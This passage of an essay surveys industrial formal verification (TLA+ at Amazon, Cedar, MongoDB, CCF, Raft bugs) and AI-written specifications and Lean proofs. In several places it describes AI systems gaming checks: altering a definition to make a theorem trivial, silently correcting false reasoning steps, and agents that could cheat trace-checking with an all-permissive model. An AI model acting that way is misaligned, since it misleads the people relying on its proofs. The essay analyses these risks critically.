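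In another case, a bug had surfaced only after months of testing, and the team had already designed and reviewed a fix. The model checker found the bug in seconds, then showed that it could still occur with the fix in place. With the lock manager, however, the engineers hadn't checked any liveness property, so the model checker missed the liveness bug.

A later version of the paper, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), reports that engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how Amazon knows that its code matches the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answer that "we do not know". They argue that a correct design is still necessary, because coding errors are very unlikely to make up for a design error.

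Amazon's engineers also had no practical way to predict certain slowdowns. Suppose a server pauses briefly and its clients' requests time out. The clients retry, which adds load, slows the server further and causes more timeouts. The system never breaks a safety property, and each request may eventually get an answer, but customers can't use the service. A specification could set a maximum response time, but Amazon's disks and networks don't guarantee one, so the property would be false. A decade later, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) ranks such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. Amazon now studies them mainly by simulation.

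The two Amazon accounts differ on how easy TLA+ is to learn. In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues wrote that engineers at every level could get useful results within two to three weeks. Brooker and Desai report that many engineers struggled as its use spread beyond the first teams. Both are probably right, because the early users included people who taught themselves in their spare time. Many teams now use P, which describes a system as a set of small state machines that send each other messages. This is closer to how engineers already think about their programs.

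Newcombe and colleagues reported that TLA+ had added significant value on all ten systems where Amazon had used it. They had introduced it there themselves, and they didn't compare its cost with that of other methods. But the bugs it found are hard to dismiss, since each came with a step-by-step example. TLA+ and P also saved money in less obvious ways. While modelling how the Aurora database commits a transaction, engineers found they could cut the process from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without making it less safe.

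### Reference models for S3's storage

Amazon's work on ShardStore, a newer part of S3 that stores customers' data on individual hard disks, addressed the question that Newcombe and colleagues couldn't answer. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team specified ShardStore with reference models, which are very simple programs that give the same answers as the real ones. ShardStore has about 44,000 lines of code, and its reference models have 450.

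For example, ShardStore has an index that records where each piece of data is. The real index is a complicated structure spread over the disk, and background tasks constantly reorganise it. The reference model is a plain lookup table in memory. A testing tool sends the same random sequence of operations to both and compares the results. Amazon runs tens of millions of such sequences before each release.

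The simplest program that satisfies this specification is the lookup table itself, which would lose everything in a power cut. The team therefore required that any data ShardStore has reported as safely stored must still be readable after a crash. A program could satisfy that by never reporting anything as safe, so the team also required that, after an orderly shutdown, ShardStore must report all data as safe. To check operations that run at the same time, the team used other tools that try out different orders of events.

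These checks kept 16 faults out of the released software. Two of the 16 were in the reference models rather than ShardStore, so even a 450-line specification had errors. As with seL4, comparing two separately written descriptions exposed these errors.

Another fault shows what random testing can find. Every piece of data on the disk had a random ID at both ends, so that the software could recognise incomplete pieces. If the end of one piece spilled onto a new page and a crash wiped out that page, the next piece started there, with the two bytes that mark the beginning of every piece. If those bytes happened to match the lost end of the ID, the broken piece looked complete, and a clean-up routine skipped the new piece and threw it away. The developer found this by running the tests on his own machine, before anyone had reviewed the change.

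Two experts worked on the models and tests for nine months and a third for three months, or 21 person-months. The models and tests were about 20% of the size of the code they checked, whereas Bornholt and colleagues cite overheads of 3 to 10 times the size of the code for full verification.

The team also found a way to prevent specification drift. It first wrote its models in specialist languages, but then switched to Rust, the language ShardStore is written in. This let engineers use the models as stand-ins for real components in their ordinary tests. When they added a feature, they often had to update the model to get those tests to work. Engineers with no background in formal methods had soon written or changed 18% of the checking code.

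The checks still missed a bug in a new cache because the tests had set the cache so large that it never ran out of space. A human reviewer caught the bug. The checks also did not cover full disks, speed, or crashes during simultaneous operations. The team was still working on the parts that interpret and route requests.

### Proofs and tests on Cedar

Cedar, a language Amazon designed for access rules, offers a chance to compare proofs with tests. A company might write a rule that lets people read task lists shared with them, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. A separate validator checks in advance that the rules can't cause certain errors when they run.

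*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Cedar team wrote a 1,673-line model in the proof assistant Lean and proved properties of it. The team wrote the production software separately, in 15,693 lines of Rust, and used millions of random inputs to check that it gave the same answers as the model.

| How the team found the bugs | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the Lean model | 4 |
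| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 |

Checking variations on a single requirement uncovered eight of the last 11 bugs, twice as many as almost 6,000 lines of proof did. The requirement was that if the software prints a rule as text and then reads the text back in, it must get the same rule. The team had no Lean model of the component that reads text and didn't need one for this check.

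The proofs were still useful because they removed errors from the model against which the team tested everything else. That model was about a tenth the size of the production code. Tests would probably have missed one of the four bugs, which could have made the validator run forever.

The proved properties alone would also have been a poor specification. Three of them are that a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule, that Cedar allows no request without a "permit" rule, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. A program that refuses every request satisfies all three. The Lean model also defines when Cedar must allow a request, which rules out such a program.

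None of this can show whether a company has written the right rules. Cedar includes a tool that can prove two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests, so a company can confirm that tidying up its rules hasn't changed their effect. But if the old rules mistakenly let interns read the payroll, equivalent new rules will too.

### MongoDB's two attempts

Engineers at the database company MongoDB had successfully used TLA+ to design parts of their main product, and they wanted to know whether the code still matched the models. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes two attempts to check.

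MongoDB engineers tried trace-checking on MongoDB Server, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. In trace-checking, the program records its steps in a trace, and a tool checks whether the specification allows that sequence. The engineers picked a 345-line specification of how servers learn which log entries the system has committed. A model checker had explored all 371,368 states of a three-server version and found no errors.

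To get the events in the right order, the engineers ran all the servers on one machine and made each one wait for the next millisecond before recording anything. Of 423 existing tests, 120 failed because they were incompatible with this arrangement. The specification also left out much of what really happens. In its BecomePrimaryByMagic step, a server becomes leader instantly, without an election. The script that combined the traces assumed there is never more than one leader, although a real system can briefly have two.

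These simplifications were deliberate, because the specification was meant for studying how servers learn about committed entries and omitted everything else to stay short. The running program had to handle what the specification omitted, so its traces didn't match. After a great deal of effort, the team gave up because it concluded that each further specification would be just as hard to check.

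The other attempt concerned Realm Sync, which merges changes people make to the same data while offline. Suppose a shared list contains milk, eggs and tea. One person deletes item 2 while another changes item 3 to coffee. When the coffee edit reaches the first person's phone, the list there no longer has an item 3, so the software has to convert the edit into a change to item 2.

For this product, the engineers wrote a new TLA+ specification and generated tests from it with a tool. The tests covered every combination of operations on lists up to a certain length and included the correct results. The engineers used them to check the existing program and a later one written in a different programming language. Davis and colleagues call the method "highly successful".

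The approach worked for Realm Sync because a merge has a definite right answer, so a test can supply two changes and check the result against it. The servers in MongoDB's main product can hold an election or fall behind at any moment, so the engineers would have had to interfere heavily with the program to make it follow a chosen sequence of events. Realm Sync was also much smaller, with three active developers instead of dozens. Few companies publish their failures, so there may be many more failed attempts like the one on MongoDB Server.

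### Trace-checking that worked on CCF

Howard and colleagues later used trace-checking successfully on CCF, the software behind a tamper-proof ledger in Microsoft's cloud. CCF uses a heavily modified version of Raft, and its developers merge an average of 16 changes a week. The TLA+ specification was written after the code, by different people.

Before the team compared traces, the specification and the code had diverged. The team had been fixing safety problems that existed only in the specification, and the code contained bugs that checking the specification could not have found.

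In one case, the leader kept a number for each other server, recording how much of the log the two shared. In the specification, this number stayed the same when a server rejected an entry, but in the code it could go down. When the team changed one line of the specification to match the code, a simulation found a sequence of 34 states that violated one of the main safety properties. The original specification had passed its checks because it did not include the error in the code Microsoft was running.

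The team found six serious bugs before they caused any known trouble for customers. One affected elections while the group of servers was changing. Suppose the old group is A, B and C, and the new group is C, D and E. During the change, a leader should need a majority in each group, but CCF required only a majority of all five servers together. Votes from C, D and E would therefore elect D, although only C belongs to the old group. If A hadn't yet received the change, it would still be using the old group and could win with votes from A and B, leaving the system with two leaders in the same term.

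CCF's operators had always added or removed one server at a time, which guarantees that the two sets of votes overlap. They did not know that this protected them from the error. Model checking took 48 hours on a 128-core machine to find it.

The existing tests had been triggering another bug without detecting it, because they checked results only at certain points and the error occurred between them. Trace-checking compares every recorded step with the specification, so it caught the bug without a new test.

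CCF's team had some advantages over MongoDB's. The relevant part of the code had only about 2,200 lines, and the team already had a test program that ran the servers in a controlled order. The team was also willing to rework the specification, which went through 107 changes. The whole effort took about two person-months, including improvements to the model checker. Trace-checking a second specification took only a week. Once the specification and the code agreed, the team designed at least one new feature in the specification first.

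Amazon has built a similar tool, PObserve, which compares logs from running services with their P specifications. Brooker and Desai think this makes specifications much more valuable, though they don't report how many bugs it has found. Trace-checking can only check what a program does while it is being recorded.

### Bugs in implementations of Raft

Raft is about as well specified and verified as any algorithm in wide use. Its creators published a TLA+ specification and a detailed guide for programmers, and the core algorithm has a machine-checked proof. Yet TW Lim, Marco Primi and Rohan Padhye of the testing company Antithesis reported in 2026 that they had found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft.

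They ran three servers, sent them random commands, disturbed the network and checked whether all three had carried out the same commands in the same order. This tested the same prefix invariant, but on running code instead of a model.

The most serious bug in HashiCorp Raft came from an attempt to make it faster. Leaders regularly send short messages, called heartbeats, to show that they are still active. HashiCorp's programmers handled these separately from the main part of the program, so that they wouldn't have to wait their turn. Suppose A is the leader in term 5, and B has just won term 6:

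1. A client asks A to store X, and A starts to prepare a log entry.
2. B's heartbeat arrives and changes A's current term to 6.
3. A finishes the entry, labels it "term 6" and sends it out.
4. B, the real leader in term 6, sends out Y for the same position in the log.

Raft relies on each pair of position and term having only one entry, so the servers can't detect the conflict. Some commit X and others commit Y.

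Raft's TLA+ specification assumes that each server finishes one task before it starts another. The guide never states this assumption or explains what could go wrong without it, and none of the implementations that Antithesis examined strictly followed it. The specification also assumes, without saying so, that a server can match every reply to the request it answers. CCF's developers had dropped this matching as well, which contributed to at least two of their six bugs.

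HashiCorp Raft had two more bugs, both in features that the TLA+ specification doesn't cover. One could leave a leader permanently unable to accept requests after a failed attempt to hand leadership to another server. In the other, a server that had fallen behind received a complete copy of the current data but kept its outdated log, contrary to the guide. It then rejected all new entries, so the leader sent the copy again, and the cycle repeated endlessly.

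Antithesis sells the system that found these bugs, so it has an interest in showing that formal methods aren't enough. It described the bugs in detail only for HashiCorp Raft, publishing the exact sequence of events and the test program, so the evidence on the other implementations is thinner. Lim expects that implementations written without a formal specification would have had far more bugs.

An AI agent that built a system from Raft's specification and guide could easily break the same unstated assumptions while trying to make the system faster.

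### Which specifications were worth writing

The specifications most worth writing were the ones engineers could reuse. Microsoft could check one locking rule against every driver, so it was worth spending months getting the rules right. The requirement that Cedar read back what it prints would suit almost any program that saves files. Amazon's TLA+ models were less reusable, but engineers could return to them when they wanted to change a design.

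Being short made these specifications easier to write and understand, but it also made some harder to connect to the code. MongoDB's 345-line specification was too abstract for trace-checking, while CCF's, which could be trace-checked, was about half as long as the code it described. ShardStore's models could be so short because they only had to return the right results, and the team handled crashes and simultaneous operations separately.

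Regularly checking the specification against the code mattered at least as much as the specification itself. The CCF team had a specification for some time but could trust it only after the team began automatically comparing it with the code at each change. If a company pays for a formal model once and never checks it again, the model will probably stop matching the program as the code changes.

Almost all of these specifications also concerned clear failures, such as lost data, crashes and servers that disagree. The model checker took four seconds to find a less clear-cut case when it checked CCF's guarantees to clients. A client could read out-of-date information from a server that had lost its position as leader but had not yet detected the change. The team decided that this was acceptable for most applications, kept the behaviour and planned to explain it better to developers. In software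 such as payroll or photo sharing, many more of the important questions require this kind of judgement about what is acceptable.

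## Theorem statements and program specifications written by AI

People wrote nearly all the specifications described so far. AI models now write many specifications by translating ordinary language into formal statements, a task known as autoformalisation. Mathematics is a good place to see how well they do it, because the statement is the main thing left to get wrong. Lean can check every step of a proof, mathematicians mostly agree on what a theorem should say, and no one has to make assumptions about real-world conditions such as wet runways or unreliable networks.

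### Buzzard's four checks

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by AI, 290 of them with Lean code. The next month Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena. He listed four questions to ask before trusting such a result:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
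3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check?

The third question matters because an AI could change a definition somewhere in a huge file and make the theorem trivial. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) names a tool, comparator, that helps with the last two questions. Compiling needs only a computer, but sometimes it has to be a powerful one. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores.

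The first question usually needs a person. Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake in two lines of code, but some statements depend on far more code. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

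For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results, the Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects it published before some of the Lean work was complete. He had no reason to think the other results would fail his checks, but for many of them nobody had yet run all four.

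### A statement older than its proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. He released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no written proof. The hypothesis is that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is ½.

The first check was easy because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before. Whoever wrote the statement had no proof to finish, so they had no reason to make it easier to prove.

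The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that all four checks had succeeded. Volunteers had put the Mathlib statement in its own file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition.

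Alpöge's release also covered related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no statements for these, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, so the release supplied its own. Some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part 0. The statement has to exclude those zeros by requiring the real part to be greater than 0, because it would be false if it required only "at least 0".

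Seventeen million lines of proof were acceptable because people had to read only about twenty of them. Programmers can sometimes get close to this. Sorting, for example, has a short, well-known specification that somebody else wrote long ago. But most companies want software for their own business, and no library contains a vetted statement of what that software should do.

### How a false step becomes provable

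AI developers also use autoformalisation to check a model's reasoning, by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. This works only if the translation preserves any mistakes in the reasoning. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that experts had found to be error-free, and on a second version of each step with a deliberate mistake in it.

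One correct step says that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 3ˣ × 9 = 5 × 9. In the altered version, 45 became 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned it into this:

for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number x satisfies the condition 3ˣ = 5. The statement is therefore vacuously true, and Lean accepts a proof of it. When Kimina translated the correct version, it let x be any real number. Then x is about 1.465, and the statement with 51 in place of 45 is false.

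Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. They had an automatic prover try to prove each translated statement and its negation, and counted how often a false step became provable. This happened often with all four specialised translation models they tested, and most often with the ones that were best at translating correct steps. That isn't surprising, because developers train such models to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made false steps provable much less often.

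*LeanSide* (2026) found the same pattern with a tool that helps students write proofs. Experts judged that the tool had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes didn't match, and the AI had fixed it in translation. An AI could likewise fix contradictions in a customer's requirements while translating them into a specification. The contradictions that Praxis found in its SHOLIS specification were useful because engineers saw them.

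Lean requires every function to return something for every input, which is another common source of error. Some matrices have no inverse, so Mathlib defines their inverse as 0. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to translate into Lean the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The set that contains only the zero matrix satisfies the agent's version of these conditions, because 0 × 0 = 0 and Mathlib's inverse of 0 is 0. But it doesn't contain the identity, so the translated claim is false. Two AI judges gave the translation 6 and 10 out of 10 for faithfulness, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

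### How often the statements are right

Zhang and colleagues used 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest models in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

| System | Compiled (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 |
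| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0 | 83.3 |

Human reviewers checked all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. So for nearly a quarter of the textbook statements, the agent produced valid Lean with a different meaning from the original.

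The agent's most useful tool let it read Lean's error messages and try again. Averaged over combinations of tools, this raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points. When the agent finished in one or two steps, 83% of its translations were faithful, compared with 12% when it took 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take more steps, which explains some of the difference, but an agent that keeps editing until the errors stop may also change the statement's meaning.

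GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were much better. An AI-assisted review of their 54 rejected translations attributed only four to translation errors. Most of the others were equivalent statements that the judge had failed to recognise, or translations of textbook statements that were themselves faulty. Suppose a fraction e of a system's translations are wrong, and the judge rejects a fraction f of the good ones and accepts a fraction m of the bad ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is

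e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose an automatic reviewer misses 10% of wrong translations and flags 10% of correct ones. If a system gets 30% of its translations wrong, 79% of the reviewer's flags will be real errors, but if the system gets 1% wrong, only 8% will be. As AI gets better at writing specifications, a reviewer of the same quality will therefore produce mostly false alarms, and people will probably start to ignore it.

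The results for the newer models have some weaknesses. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 took part in reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The statements were also standard, and Mathlib covers most of their concepts.

### Specifications for small programs

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) did a similar test for programs. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked AI agents to write formal specifications for them in Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. Each specification had one part describing valid inputs and another describing correct outputs.

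A simple task illustrates what can go wrong: given a sorted list and a number k, find the first position of k, or return −1 if k isn't there.

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the one before | Rejects a valid list such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| Doesn't require the list to be sorted | Accepts an invalid list such as [3, 2, 3] |
| Requires the answer to be a position in the list | Rejects −1 when k is missing |
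| Allows any position where k occurs | Accepts the third 20 when the answer should be the first |

Ordinary Verus specifications are for the verifier and can't run on examples. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to turn specifications into runnable checks, then tested each check on inputs and outputs it should accept and others it should reject. Many test cases came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors invent to break each other's programs.

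The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right. Other leading models got 51% to 58%, and open models 21% to 26%. The incorrect specifications repeatedly left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. The agents often failed to write a correct specification for problems they could program correctly, so a company might get better software by asking for the program directly than by having the agent satisfy its own specification.

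The true scores were probably a little lower, because the measured success rate kept falling as the researchers added test cases. The hacks exposed mistakes that the official tests had missed. But these models are several months old, and newer ones would probably do better, as they did on textbook theorems. Contest problems are also unusually precise, because problem setters specify every input limit and check that each answer is either right or wrong, which few customers do.

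### Errors that AI judges miss

Companies may want to use one AI model to check specifications that another has written. In the Verus experiment, an AI judge missed 26% of the failures that running the specifications had exposed. The two judges that Zhang and colleagues used did better. A human expert found errors in 3 of 70 translations that both had accepted. If that rate held for all 131 accepted translations, about six were wrong, so the judges missed about one error in ten.

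AI checking can also fail badly on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean and had mainly used AI to check that the translations were faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reaction of Lean users. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. Another reader found that the algebraic geometry translations covered only what Mathlib already contained.

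### Models of existing systems

When an AI writes a specification for an existing system, it has to describe what the code does. SysMoBench tests this by asking models for TLA+ specifications of real programs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the verification company Runtime Verification, report in *The proof is in the spec* that leading models scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the code.

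SysMoBench reports that when Claude was asked to describe the Raft implementation in the database Etcd, it returned more or less the specification that Raft's creators had published. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, a model described how servers vote in ZooKeeper, a coordination service. The real program overwrites a server's old vote when it receives a new one, but the specification kept both.

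Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, deal with this by testing the specification against the running program, as people did on CCF. Specula is a system of AI agents that work without human help:

1. The agents read the code, documentation, bug reports and revision history, and write invariants with evidence for each one.
2. They write a TLA+ model that includes the details relevant to those invariants.
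3. They record what the real program does and check that the model allows it, making repairs until the two agree.
4. A model checker searches the model for violations of the invariants.
5. The agents try to reproduce each violation in the real program.

An agent could cheat in the third step by writing a model that allows anything. The model checker would then find many violations that the agents couldn't reproduce. The two checks together make cheating much harder than either would alone.

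Copying a textbook invariant could also cause false alarms. In Raft, a majority of servers must have a committed entry on disk. But users can configure MongoDB to report an entry as committed when a majority have it only in memory, which is faster and less safe. Specula found this decision in the revision history and used a weaker invariant.

Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB, whose own engineers had once given up on trace-checking it. Cheng and colleagues reproduced all the bugs in the real code. They reported 89 to developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

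Mistakes in AI-written specifications do little harm when the goal is to find bugs, because a wrong invariant mostly wastes computer time. But a missing invariant leaves bugs undiscovered, and the 249 successes don't show how many. Invariants taken from a program's code and history describe what its developers decided, so they can't show whether MongoDB's users understand that a "committed" entry might disappear in a power cut.

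### Proof attempts that expose bad statements

Trying to prove a statement is a good way to find some mistakes in it. Nobody can prove the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, and an automatic prover would find the counterexample almost immediately. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most human reviewers accepted two translations that Lean checks then showed to be wrong. One was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

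*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) documents the same process in a much larger AI project on quantum complexity theory. The formal statements changed during the project, which also produced 25 notes on gaps and uncovered a false assumption. Work on the seL4 proofs had led to similar corrections to its specifications.

Buzzard relies on this effect when he says the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true and the proof would still succeed.

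Proof attempts therefore expose statements that claim too much but often miss those that claim too little, much as Microsoft found with its driver rules. A prover can find some weak statements if someone asks it to check whether their conditions can ever hold. For example, it could derive a contradiction from "x is a natural number and 3ˣ = 5" without knowing what the user wanted. But this check wouldn't help with the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, because that specification has no impossible condition.

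Open problems are especially hard to state correctly because there is no known proof to test the statement against. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project collects Lean statements of such problems, including a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. A few years ago, if a computer had quickly settled a famous problem in such a collection, the most likely explanation by far would have been a mistake in the statement. Now that AI does solve famous problems, an expert has to read the statement to find out whether the AI solved the intended problem or a misstated one.

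### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Bastounis and colleagues object to treating a Lean proof as confirmation of the written proof that comes with it. One of their examples is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

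Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point the written proof controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five. Elsewhere, the two proofs reach different bounds by different arguments. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct.

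Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore ignore the difference, but it matters to people who want to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its intermediate results. In software, the danger is that a manager approves an English description while the verifier checks a formal specification that differs from it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate all mathematics faithfully. A textbook may refer to "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution", and no program can always determine whether such an n exists. If it doesn't, Lean's convention is that the smallest element of an empty set is 0, so anything proved from a careless translation will be about 0. This is a real risk, but the theorem only rules out a translator that never fails. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine whether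 another program will finish, but engineers have since proved that many particular programs do.

### The objection from 1979

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read its proof, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it. The three expected formal verification to fail because proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody does this. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) makes the same argument about OpenAI's 722 papers, which it calls "industrial pollution".

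DeMillo and Lipton begin with definitions. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler claimed that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before deciding which solids the theorem was about. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI to prove theorems about badly chosen definitions and leave people to discover the flaws.

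This fairly describes the errors that Zhang and colleagues counted. But Lean would have required Euler to define his solids at the start, and he could not have proved the formula if his definition had included picture frames. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann hypothesis has already disproved that prediction.

They also object that Lean is itself a program with bugs. In 2026 it accepted an AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. This is why Buzzard's fourth check exists. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers used several checkers written by different people. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. One could still doubt that proof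 or the hardware, but an error would have to get past all of the checkers.

DeMillo and Lipton also point out that OpenAI has withdrawn some of its papers. Buzzard mentions three that were retracted because of a sign error. None of them came with Lean code, so the retractions support machine checking more than they count against it.

Their last point is that an unreadable proof teaches people nothing. Many mathematicians agree, and explaining Alpöge's 17 million lines will take years. Readability matters less for software. Passengers on line 14 of the Paris Métro, for example, benefit from the proofs about its software without learning anything from them.

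*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the 1979 paper was right about where trust comes from, even though machine checking succeeded. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thinks human judgement now belongs before the proof, in choosing the formal statement, and after it, in understanding why the theorem is true. A journal reviewer had suggested that he formalise his paper on magic squares in Lean. When he did, he discovered that his argument depended on a claim he had never proved.

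In software, readers are most needed before the proof, to check the specification. Mathematicians have discussed the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and experts had vetted the Mathlib version before Alpöge proved it. But when an AI writes a new specification for one company's payroll, it may have only one reader, who may not know the language it is written in.

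## AI-written proofs about Signal and open-source libraries

Until recently, few companies could consider a full proof of their software, because people had to write it, which took 11 person-years for seL4. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics, since proofs are unusually safe to leave to a language model. If the model makes something up, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than trust handwritten code.

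His forecast largely came true within a year. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic programs, at a cost of a few dollars per line of Rust code. At $200,000 per person-year, the proofs for seL4 cost about $250 per line. The seL4 team had a harder task, because functions such as SHA-3 have exact published standards, while a kernel's designers have to work out for themselves what it should guarantee. But that difference probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

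### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Fuzzing means feeding a program many semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more harnesses, small programs that pass a string of bytes to the library's functions. A harness for an image library might open the bytes as a picture and then close it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it took a few weeks and covered 239 harnesses. The theorem has the same form for each harness H:

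for every input x under 64 MB, H(x) exits normally

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error such as writing past the end of a reserved block, and no failed assertions (checks inside a program that stop it when they fail). A fuzzer can only sample the inputs. There are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ inputs of exactly 100 bytes alone, so no amount of fuzzing could test them all.

Nobody had to write a separate specification for each library because, as *Pre-QED* (2026) explains, the harness itself defines what counts as correct. Many harnesses check for more than crashes. One for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. If that harness always exits normally, compression never loses data.

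Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the proof assistant Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One bug in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, so trying to prove that code meets even a very weak specification can expose many bugs.

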